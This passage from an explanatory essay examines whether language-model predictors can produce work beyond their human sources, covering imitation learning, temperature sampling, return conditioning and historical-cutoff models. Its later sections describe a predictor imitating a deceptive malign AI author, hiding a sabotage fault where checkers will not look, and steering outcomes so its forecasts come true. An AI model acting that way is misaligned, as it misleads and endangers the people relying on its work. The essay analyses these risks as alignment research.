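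Gwern Branwen replied that a language model could do this kind of learning in text. In the board game Go, he suggested, the model could write out a position with an estimate of each move's value, look ahead, write down better estimates and then update its weights on them. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree, because his point was that something has to update the weights, and Gwern's scheme does that.

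Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI had started the exchange, thinks imitation could supply the learning too. People learn, so an accurate enough imitation of a person over several months would also have to learn. Its training would still aim only at accurate imitation. He thinks future imitators could even continue AlphaZero's progress, given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero needed. Byrnes considers this implausible. He also warns against adding another learning method to an imitator and assuming that the imitator stays safe. For example, if a system learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts and then trains on its score, it will soon stop being kind.

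Nobody has yet built the imitator Wyeth describes, so the disagreement is unresolved. The success of today's agents on long tasks doesn't settle it, because developers train them on results as well as on human text. The issue probably matters little for a footbridge, because an engineer on such a job mostly learns facts about the site, which fit in the project notes. It matters far more for original research, where people may spend months forming ideas that nobody had at the start.

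### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could avoid many of these mistakes if it knew when to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues designed one that does. It keeps a large set of models of the demonstrator, each with a probability based on the demonstrator's decisions so far, and it takes seriously only the more probable ones. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of those models gives. Whatever probability is left over goes to asking the demonstrator. With invented numbers for the pile depth:

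| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12 metres | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 16 metres | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ask the engineer | | | | 0.5 |

If later evidence rules out model C, the minimums rise to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of asking falls to 0.1. The imitator avoids self-delusion because it updates its probabilities only on the demonstrator's decisions, never on its own.

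Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rarer over time and that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model of the demonstrator stays among the models the imitator considers. The true model's initial probability is w, and α is a threshold the designers choose. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

Their main safety result applies to disasters that would almost never happen with the demonstrator in charge throughout. It limits how likely such a disaster is with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays among those the imitator treats as plausible. The limit shrinks towards zero as the demonstrator's own chance of causing the disaster does. The proof assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't need a world that can restart after each failure, so it suits work on a town's only river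 bank.

The guarantee is still far too weak to use. Even in a favourable case, with w = 0.1, α = 0.001, ten possible actions and 100 steps, the formula gives a limit below 100% only for disasters that the engineer would cause less than about once in 10 to the power of 127,000 projects. This is a worst-case bound, and the imitator may do much better in practice. In a simulation of the travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the agent, it asked roughly 487 times in about 12,300 requests, and no client left in any of twenty runs.

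The method is also hard to apply in practice. The set of models must contain an exact description of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues accept is infeasible in many settings. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they give no general way to get one. Somebody also has to be available to answer queries. But developers can use the idea without the guarantee, by training several imitators and calling in a person when the imitators disagree. Other groups have found this kind of deferral useful in experiments. It fails when all the imitators make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same text.

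### Running the predictor in a loop

On a real project, the model would run in a loop. It writes a request, software or a person carries it out, the result goes into the record, and the model runs again. Real results can then correct the model's mistakes. For example, a soil test replaces a guess, and a failed strength calculation exposes an undersized beam before anyone orders steel. If such checks keep the effect of each mistake small, errors should grow in proportion to the length of the project, as in Ross and colleagues' second bound. But the model has to respond sensibly when a check fails, and records of projects that went smoothly contain few examples of that.

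How often to look at the results is a separate choice. A robot that carries out several actions before looking again makes fewer decisions, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often defend this practice as a way to limit compounding errors. But the robot can't react to what happens until it looks again. Similarly, the council could have the model plan a month of work at once or reconsider every morning. It could also split the work among many short runs, though the parts might not fit together.

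The loop also lets the model's outputs affect its later inputs. Cohen and colleagues observe that people often call a program's outputs "actions" when they have this effect. Each run may still be only a prediction, but the system around it orders materials, compares the results with the plan and issues corrections until the bridge is built, so the system as a whole behaves like an agent.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. A checker can cross out a wrong pile depth in a report, but in the loop that depth is an instruction to a piling crew, so the checker has to see it before the crew starts work.

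## Asking for work beyond what any human expert has done

Suppose the council wants a 40-metre footbridge that weighs two tonnes and still carries a full crowd, and no engineer has ever designed one. Someone can still write the opening of a report that announces such a design, and a faithful predictor will continue it with whatever usually follows such an opening. If one page in a million announces a real solution to a problem of this kind, and one in ten thousand announces a mistaken or invented one, then only about 1% of the announcements are true. The predictor would then write a working design about 1% of the time and a confident report of a useless bridge the other 99%. The GPT-3.5 sample headed as a technical report fits this pattern, since it was presented as a full solution to the alignment problem but contained none.

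Even the 1% figure holds only if the model can write a real solution. Its training data contains no such solution, so the model would have to generalise by working out a design from what it knows about steel, loads and engineers. If it can't, what it writes for the successful engineer will only be a guess laid out like a working design.

Hubinger and colleagues define the max-human level as what a highly capable group could achieve in about five years under ideal conditions, and use it as the limit of what a model can produce by predicting people. Because this level depends on what people could do, it extends well beyond what anyone has written. For example, perhaps nobody has ever given twenty excellent engineers five years and a generous budget to design a two-tonne footbridge. If such a group would succeed, the design is within the max-human level, and a good enough model of engineers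 could in principle predict their report. Above that level, no human could have written the text, and an AI may become its most likely author.

### Picking the best of what experts write

Many requests need only an unusually good piece of ordinary work. A user could rank the reports a model might write for a prompt and pick one at random from the top thousandth. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, analysed this rule as a way of choosing actions. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions humans would take, instead of taking the highest-scoring option.

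The rule limits how much more likely any unwanted event can become. For an event E:

p(E | top q) = p(E and top q) ÷ q ≤ p(E) ÷ q

The inequality holds because E and selection into the top fraction can't occur together more often than E occurs. With q = 0.001, selection makes no event more than a thousand times as likely. If one report in a million contains a falsified weld inspection, at most one in a thousand of the selected reports does. If the original rate is one in 500, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The worst case arises when the fault raises a report's rank, for instance because a grader likes spotless inspection records.

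Drawing n reports and keeping the best has a similar limit. The chosen report can be faulty only if at least one of the n is, so its chance of a fault is at most n times that of a single report. If each report has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, the best of ten thousand could have a chance as high as one in a hundred.

The same limit applies to conditioning on a good event, such as a report ranking in the top thousandth. If one report in a million contains the idea that the two-tonne bridge needs, at most one in a thousand of the top-ranked reports will contain it, and only if the ranking places reports with that idea at the top. If the model gives an idea zero probability, no amount of selection will produce it. To do much better than its sources, a predictor needs some way to make good work more likely than it was among the people in its data.

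### Averaging out mistakes

One such way is to change how the program samples. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) ÷ Σ_z p(z)^(1/T)

The sum is over all options z. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. As T falls towards zero, the most likely option gets nearly all the probability.

Suppose that in a certain chess position, experts find the right move 40% of the time and scatter the rest evenly over four wrong moves, at 15% each. Compare a position where 40% find the right move and the other 60% all make the same mistake. The chance that the model plays the right move is:

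| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | 92.7% | 16.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.7% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts. It removes mistakes that differ from expert to expert and reinforces those that most of them share.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can play chess better than the people it learned from. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of Lichess games, leaving out games with players above a chosen rating. The networks were not given the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

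They also proved that temperature was necessary in their idealised setting. If every expert is equally likely to face every position, a perfect imitator at T = 1 scores the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the best of them. (Their proof defines temperature by a slightly different formula, which also settles on the most likely option as T approaches zero.)

The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the network capped at 1000, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The network chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

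Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain vanished at the highest cap because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a careless 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher caps. That supports their explanation, although the measurement left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful networks also finished at about the same rating, so the gain could instead have vanished because networks of that size can't play any better. Training a larger network on the 1500-capped games would help to separate the two explanations.

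Zhang and colleagues say that this effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. People already play every move in the vote.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the experiment with facts. They built a web of invented facts, created artificial experts who each believed a mixture of true and false ones, and trained a small language model on paragraphs generated from those beliefs. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. The experts' errors were independent by design, and those of human experts are probably less so.

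Engineers learn from the same textbooks and follow the same codes, so they make some of the same errors. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways under walkers when it opened in 2000, because designers at the time gave little thought to the sideways force of a crowd. A predictor trained on footbridge reports from the 1990s would probably also have failed to check for that force, and a lower sampling temperature would have made the omission more likely.

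Long documents add another difficulty, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose 60% of engineers would propose an arch, in many versions, most of them flawed, and 40% would propose the same sound truss. The truss is the most common complete design, but "arch" is the most likely word where the report names the type of bridge. At a very low temperature, the model writes "arch" there and goes on to describe an arch.

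### Combining what different people know

A predictor can also outperform all of its sources by drawing on each where that source is strong. For example, if a structural engineer and a soil specialist each answer correctly 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on an exam split evenly between the two fields. If each writes 95% of the pages in their own field, a faithful predictor will be right 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87% of the time, in both fields. This doesn't require sampling at a low temperature. If both experts wrote equally often about both fields, the predictor's score would fall to 60%.

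The gain comes from p(a | c), the weight on each author. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if:

average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

Here r is the expert's score on a question, g is the probability that this expert is the one writing about it, and the average is over the exam questions. The condition means that people have to write more about what they know than about what they don't. In the experiments, artificial experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their subjects. Internet writing on soil mechanics probably meets this condition better than internet writing on nutrition.

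Questions that no single expert can answer are harder. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on such questions using pairs of linked facts. A similar question would ask for the capital of the country where a certain engineer was born, when one expert knows the birthplace and another knows the capital. The model, which had a billion weights, had learned the single facts almost perfectly and had seen 80,000 examples of linked pairs in which one expert knew both facts. When different experts knew the two facts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised its accuracy to 37%.

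When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy passed 60%. Splitting the question this way means that some expert knows the answer to each half, so the model only has to find the right expert twice. This is a reason to let a predictor write out an engineer's reasoning when the work crosses several fields. However, the test involved joining two facts by a known route, and Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. A two-tonne bridge may need a new idea rather than a combination of facts that experts already know.

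### More time and more copies

People usually do better work with more time and more colleagues, so one could ask the model to predict what experts would produce if they had both. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on an observation of a researcher starting a project, then sampling an observation of the outcome a year later. More generally, they want to extract the results of long research projects that never took place.

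This is the most direct route towards the max-human level, and its appeal is speed. If a model could write out one engineer's working day in ten minutes, it would produce five years of work, at 230 working days a year, in about eight days. Twenty runs in parallel would do the work of a team.

A model asked only for the final report still has to infer a year of hidden thinking as it writes. Writing out the year step by step makes this easier, but errors can compound along the way, and a model with fixed weights may not learn as the researcher would. Simulating the work also can't produce new measurements. If the engineers would have spent a month loading a trial beam until it broke, the model can only predict the breaking load, and its prediction is limited by its knowledge of the material.

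Running the model many times helps most when someone can recognise a successful result. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a sound design, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. This works well for proofs that a computer can check. But if a design's faults would appear only after ten years, the user can't tell which of the 1,000 reports to keep.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the tasks they have in mind as slightly or "narrowly" superhuman, and they apply that label to one task at a time. By their definition, a system that runs many narrowly superhuman simulated minds for long stretches of simulated time is still only narrowly superhuman. Its total work could therefore far exceed that of any human team while each separate step stayed near the human range.

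### Asking for a score nobody has reached

A more direct approach is to put the desired quality into the prompt as a number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this for games and simulated robots in *Decision Transformer*. They recorded past attempts as sequences of situations, actions and "returns-to-go", where the return-to-go at step t is the sum of all rewards still to come:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

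The network learned only to predict the next action from what had happened so far and the total reward that followed. To use it, the researchers specified the total reward they wanted, let the network choose an action, subtracted the reward it earned from that total, and repeated. Asking for a higher total generally produced better play.

A return above any in the data poses a problem, because a conditional probability is a ratio:

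p(action | return) = p(action and return) ÷ p(return)

If the requested return never occurs in the data, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The network's output then depends on how it extends the pattern it has learned. This sometimes works. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that requesting more than the best recorded score could still raise the score achieved. Suppose the bridge designs in the data weigh between 25 and 60 tonnes. A request for 24 tonnes would probably produce a design with slightly thinner steel, while a request for two tonnes could produce one with steel far too thin to carry the load and a strength check that wrongly shows it is safe.

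Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) avoided picking a number by hand in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, which trained one network on dozens of Atari games. Their network also predicts which returns are likely from the current position. They then tilt that prediction towards high returns:

p(R | expert) ∝ p(R) × exp(κR)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", R is the return on a fixed scale, and κ sets how strongly to favour high returns. Suppose from some position the network gives a 90% chance to a poor return of 0.2, 9.9% to a fair return of 0.6 and 0.1% to an excellent return of 1. With κ = 10, the tilted chances are about 10%, 58% and 32%. The formula can raise the chance of a high return only if the network already gives that return some probability. It has the same form as Korbak and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning with a penalty, with the return in place of the reward.

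Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out when such requests succeed, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* For a model that has learned its data perfectly, they proved that:

target − achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. α is the share of recorded attempts that reached the target, measured from the starting point where that share is smallest. ε is the chance at each step that the world does something other than its usual response. The bound also requires the target to fall by exactly the reward earned at each step, as it does in *Decision Transformer*. For ten steps, with ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1 out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in ten thousand reached the target, the bound grows to about 100, which is uninformative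 because the shortfall can't exceed 10. If no attempt reached the target, α is zero and there is no guarantee.

The data also has to contain whole attempts that reached the target. A report on one bridge with an excellent foundation and a report on another with an excellent deck don't provide an example of a bridge with both. Older reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each intermediate situation, so they can join the good half of one attempt to the good half of another. Conditioning on the return has no built-in way to do this, though a language model may do some of it by combining what different authors know.

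*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows a separate problem, which is that conditioning on a good outcome selects lucky people along with skilled ones. Suppose 10% of engineers skip the soil test. Half of them find firm ground and open their bridge a month early, and the other half have to start again. Of the 90% who test the soil, 2% open a month early. About 74% of the bridges that open early therefore come from engineers who skipped the test. A model asked for a bridge that opened a month early will usually imitate one of these engineers, but the request doesn't change the chance that the real ground is soft.

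They propose grouping past attempts by features that chance didn't affect, such as whether the engineer tested the soil, and conditioning on the group's average result. This would be harder with ordinary text, because it is seldom clear from a company history, for example, which of the founder's decisions were wise and which were lucky gambles.

### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Experiments can partly answer whether a predictor can generalise beyond everyone whose writing it was trained on. They need problems whose answers are known to the examiners but absent from the training data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

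Telling a current model to forget the last century is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. (Some safety researchers are interested in old text for another reason, since no AI wrote any of it.)

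The largest of these in the spring of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose asking it for later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They report no results on those yet, but they did measure how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

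*Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks …* (The Decoder, 2026) reports how talkie, the language model in the title, described the year 2026. It predicted a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the answer is a poor forecast even by the standards of its time. It is a much better imitation of an old magazine article about the future, which is what a faithful predictor would produce if nothing in the prompt made a careful forecaster the most likely author.

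Levine and colleagues also tested a skill that no author in the data had. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward by five, and it wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus. That took some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it went only slightly beyond the example.

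Failures by these models are hard to interpret because the models are weak in general. Computer transcriptions of old print are full of errors, and in one comparison, training on them was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also did worse than a matching model trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation, even after its makers removed questions from the test that nobody in 1930 could have answered.

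Successes need checking too. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war, probably from later prefaces, footnotes or misdated books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The test measures how well the model predicts a description of each event and whether it can answer a question about it. Correct answers about events after the cut-off suggest a leak. Even if the test finds no leaks about well-known events, a stray footnote in the training data could still describe the discovery under test.

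Researchers have tried Hassabis's question on a smaller scale. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the journalist 张 (2026) summarises *Nature*'s reporting on Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the thought experiment about a man in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, often by repeating the phrasing of old physics books.

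Producing general relativity would be very hard even for a much stronger predictor. In 1911 several theories of gravity looked possible, and physicists such as Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström soon published rivals to Einstein's. A faithful predictor with a 1911 cut-off, given the heading "A new theory of gravitation", should spread its probability over many such attempts, most of them wrong. The prompt could add that the theory accounts for the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital motion, which astronomers had already measured. The same claim could appear in a paper with a wrong theory, but an examiner can do the calculation and discard the theories that fail.

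Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that no such prompt would be enough. He divides reasoning into deduction, which draws consequences from premises; induction, which finds rules in many examples; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive Einstein's results from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally unable to produce the assumptions, because there was too little data in 1915 to find them by induction and premises can't be deduced. He thinks models would need a physically consistent simulation of the world to reason from.

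His historical point about scarce data is strong, but his conclusion also requires that prediction can never produce abduction inside a network. An accurate predictor of physicists would have to anticipate their new hypotheses as well as their calculations, and nobody has shown that training can't produce such a predictor. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which 张 also describes, gives a better reason for doubt. They trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but when the researchers examined what it had learned, they found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A predictor can fit its data with a patchwork of rules that gives no guidance in situations unlike those it covers.

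Tests on current commercial and open models avoid the problem of weak training, but these models have gone through heavy post-training and may have been trained on the answers. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used further training to suppress a model's memory of a well-known algorithm, then asked it to solve the problem the algorithm was invented for. The models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms. Preventing a model from writing the algorithm's name, without changing its memory, cut the recovery rate by 19% to 39%. Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after this suppression as an approximate upper limit on the ability to invent, because traces of the algorithm may survive. But the rate could understate that ability if the suppression damaged other knowledge the model needed.

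*InquiTree* (2026) compares AI agents on research problems from papers published before and after each model's training data ends. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. The drop is consistent with the models relying partly on having read the earlier results, but the pool holds only 30 papers, and the later ones may be harder.

In a stricter test, *OpenFrontiers* (October 2026) gave seven recent models 40 mathematical results to rediscover without web access, and accepted an answer only with a proof that a computer could verify. The models solved between zero and three of the 40, or up to seven when the testers made them continue after they stopped. Some failures reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models ended most attempts within a few minutes, although they had three hours for each problem.

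The best counterexample to the view that models can't go beyond their sources also comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. Mullainathan called the disproof real conceptual progress, because the system introduced small new abstractions and did more than search by brute force. He added that the system still worked by combining ideas that mathematicians had already published.

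## When the likeliest author is a deceptive or superhuman AI

The Erdős disproof changes who a predictor should expect to write the next proof of its kind. Until recently, a proof that settled an 80-year-old conjecture almost certainly had a human author. A model trained on later text also has to allow for an AI author, and should give that possibility more weight when the conjecture is harder. Hubinger and colleagues described this shift in 2023 and counted it among the major dangers of their proposal, because the model may end up imitating an AI whose advice nobody should follow.

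### From a strong answer to an AI author

They explain the shift with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose programs played 1% of the games in a collection, and half of their games reach a standard that only one human game in 100,000 reaches. A game of that standard is then about 500 times as likely to come from a program as from people.

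AIs could also become the likeliest authors of research papers and bridge designs. As AI systems publish more text, any given page is more likely to be written by an AI, and as the systems improve, this becomes especially true of the good pages. If the user then asks for something better than people normally produce, the request rules out most human authors.

An AI author need not be dangerous. The system that disproved Erdős's conjecture did useful mathematics, and much of the machine-written text on the web probably comes from ordinary chatbots. To explain how the likeliest author could be a malign AI, Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a full solution to the alignment problem that appears one year from now. People might have found it, but they are very unlikely to do so that quickly. Alternatively, a deceptive AI might have published a false solution to manipulate its readers.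 If the model gives the second explanation a higher probability, it will write what such an AI would publish.

The AI in this scenario only has to publish something that would mislead people if a predictor showed it to them today. Not every malign AI would do this, but the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor represents that fact. Hubinger and colleagues respond to the objection that this is far-fetched by arguing that a full solution within a year by the normal route is also very improbable. Any explanation of such a strange page is improbable, and the predictor has to find the least improbable one.

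They add that the training data need not contain any malign AI. A predictor that can represent the possibility that a malign AI wrote a text gives it some probability, and that probability rises when the text contains work that people were unlikely to produce. By this reasoning, predictors would start imitating malign superintelligent AIs before any existed.

### The odds, and the floor they set

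The author-mixture formula turns this into a calculation. With two possible authors, a human and a malign AI, the odds that the AI wrote the output are:

P(AI) × P(output | AI) ÷ [P(human) × P(output | human)]

Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to a malign AI that would certainly produce the text, so that the top of the fraction is 10⁻⁶. P(human) is so close to one that it can be ignored. The result then depends on how likely a human was to produce the text:

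| Chance that a human produces the text | Odds of malign AI to human | Probability of the malign AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The prior probability of a malign AI author is the same in every row, and only the difficulty of the request changes. An AI author with a prior of one in a million becomes nearly certain once a human author is a hundred times less likely than that.

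This limits how improbable a condition can be and still be safe. Hubinger and colleagues reason that a superintelligent AI could fake any observation and work out which observations people would ask for. As the request gets stranger, the fraction's denominator therefore shrinks but its numerator doesn't. Once the chance that humans would produce what the condition describes falls below the prior on a malign AI, the predicted text is more likely than not to be that AI's. To keep the AI's share below 1% in the example, the user would have to avoid any condition less likely than about one in 10,000. Adding a line to the prompt saying that no powerful AI exists doesn't remove this limit, since the AI could have faked that line too.

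Users don't choose the floor and may not know where it is, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to a malign AI already existing. That probability could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a strong predictor. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could be enough to raise it. The model may also assign the condition a much lower probability than the user would. For example, a council may consider its request ambitious but reasonable when the model puts the chance of such a plan at one in a billion.

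Each step of a long project makes human experts less likely to be the authors, compared with an AI. If the council feeds one run's output into the next, the improbabilities multiply, because a year of research is unlikely to appear overnight. Four stages with a 1 in 100 chance each have a joint chance of 1 in 100 million. Hubinger and colleagues see a limit to this, because at some point the model will correctly conclude that a predictor like itself did the work. They don't find that reassuring, since the model may not think the most likely such predictor is benign.

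However, they also mention that a model shown an astonishing piece of research might infer that the page comes from a world where the whole field is further along. The research would be much less surprising in such a world, so the probability that a human wrote it would stop falling. Whether a model would make that inference is unknown.

The assumption that P(output | AI) is one deserves more scrutiny than the prior, because the probability depends on the subject. An AI that wanted power would have an obvious reason to publish false alignment research, but much less reason to publish false footbridge designs. If only one malign AI in a thousand would publish the text in question, the numerator drops to 10⁻⁹. With a human chance of one in 100 million, the odds of AI authorship are then 1 to 10 instead of 100 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor is lower when P(output | AI) is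 below one.

The two-author formula also leaves out the most common explanation of an amazing claim: somebody made a mistake. Suppose people announce a mistaken or invented two-tonne bridge on one page in 10,000 and a real one on one page in 100 million. Given only the announcement, human error is the likelier explanation. Now suppose the prompt adds checkers' signatures and ten years of clean inspection records. A mistaken design would get these only one time in a million, whereas a real design would have them and a malign AI could fake them.

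| Author | Share after the announcement alone | Share after the signatures and records |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken or inventing human | 99% | 0.01% |
| Human with a real design | 0.01% | 1% |
| Malign AI | 1% | 99% |

The extra evidence makes a real human design a hundred times more likely, but it does the same for the malign AI, which therefore remains a hundred times more likely than the human design. Detailed corroboration was suggested as a fix for prompts that look like parody or fiction, and it works well if people can do what the prompt requests. If the request is far beyond human ability, corroboration rules out harmless explanations such as parody and fiction but still leaves the malign AI as the likely author.

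Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if malign AIs are unlikely to exist, asking a predictor for very advanced work is fairly safe, but the world was already fairly safe. If malign AIs are likely, the predictor will tend to imitate them. Unless someone finds a way around this, the method works only where people need it least. Their proposed remedies all try to make a human author more likely or an AI author less likely.

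### What a weaker model could write

A model that imitates a superintelligent AI can't exceed its own ability, so its imitation will be wrong in many ways. Hubinger and colleagues think the imitation could still do harm. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human intelligence. With hundreds of such people, they say, the danger could become existential. The model needs only the idea, which people already have, that such an AI could exist and might try to do dangerous things.

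In the footbridge example, imitating a malign author is worse than ordinary incompetence. A careless engineer's errors could be anywhere, and a checker will see many of them. A model imitating an author who wants the bridge to fail would get the bending moment right, because the checker will recalculate it, and would put the fault somewhere less visible, such as a steel grade that turns brittle in hard frost. Designing such a fault takes far less skill than designing a two-tonne bridge, so a model that can't meet the request may still be able to write a convincing and dangerous answer to it.

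The comparison with a human researcher only supports harm on a human scale, though. Any competent predictor carries a risk of sabotage that a clever human could plan. But a predictor would need to be far better than people at manipulation to write text that controls its readers in ways no human writer could.

### Predictions that affect the world, and data that might be simulated

A predictor could also do harm by taking account of its own influence. Suppose a council asks whether its contractor will survive the year and shows the answer to the firm's suppliers. If the model predicts survival, the suppliers give credit and the firm survives 80% of the time. If it predicts failure, they demand cash and the firm fails 95% of the time. A model that picks whichever answer is most likely to come true will predict failure, and the firm will probably fail because of it. Hubinger and colleagues give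 a similar example of a forecast that sets off a fall in share prices. The training data can't settle whether a model behaves this way, because its predictions never affected those data and training therefore neither rewards nor penalises attention to such effects. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that a model could plausibly pursue accuracy like this, not that models generally will. If one did, it would favour outcomes that are easy to predict, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Users would reject forecasts that looked terrible, so the model would also have an incentive to find futures that merely look good.

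The other route begins with a predictor that gives some probability to its training data and prompt coming from a simulation. It could then predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to change something. A future malign AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation and choosing what happens in them. Conditioning on very unlikely events makes a simulation seem more probable, since a lucky result from a random number generator is easier to arrange in a simulation than in the world. The chance of being in a simulation therefore sets another floor on the risk, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that conditioning can remove it, because anything in a prompt could also happen in a simulation. They would prefer a model that treats its data as the output of one particular physical collection process. Cohen and Hutter consider the related story about broadcasting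 beings needlessly complicated, and add that if it were the simpler explanation, people ought to believe it about their own lives. That reply is persuasive about the prior, but it doesn't address a prompt so strange that the simpler explanations also fit badly.

### How finely models judge authorship

The floor argument assumes a model that keeps track of one-in-a-million possibilities and weighs them correctly. There is little evidence that models do anything like this. Hubinger and colleagues offer a single sample, in which a GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article under the heading "The future of AI". The article warned about unemployment and misuse, and ended by stating that an AI had written it. They take this to mean that, by the end, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. When they put the authorship line at the start of the article, the model filled in the name Sophia.

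The writer may have changed from Sophia to an AI because the model inferred from its own bland text that a machine had written it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the cause could instead be the authorship line at the end of the article, which may appear mostly in machine-written articles. They also note that post-training may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI. When they repeated the prompts later, they got different outputs. Models of the same generation accepted a news report of snow in New York in July, so they missed much plainer clues than the ones the floor argument depends on.

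Karvonen's chess networks are better evidence that predictors estimate who is playing, but his probe only separated weak players from strong ones. Recognising broad groups that appear in millions of games is a different task from assigning the right probability to an author who never appeared in the training data.

The second task might go badly, probably because training does little to pin down the probability that the model gives to a malign AI author. Suppose no page in the training data comes from such an author, so that a probability of zero would fit the data best. Giving it a probability of one in a million instead raises the average training penalty by at most about 0.000001 per page, and a probability of one in 10,000 raises it by at most 0.0001. Both increases are tiny next to the penalty for a single badly predicted word, but the odds of a malign author differ by a factor of 100.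 Which author the model imitates would therefore depend mostly on how the network happens to generalise from stories, news and essays about AI.

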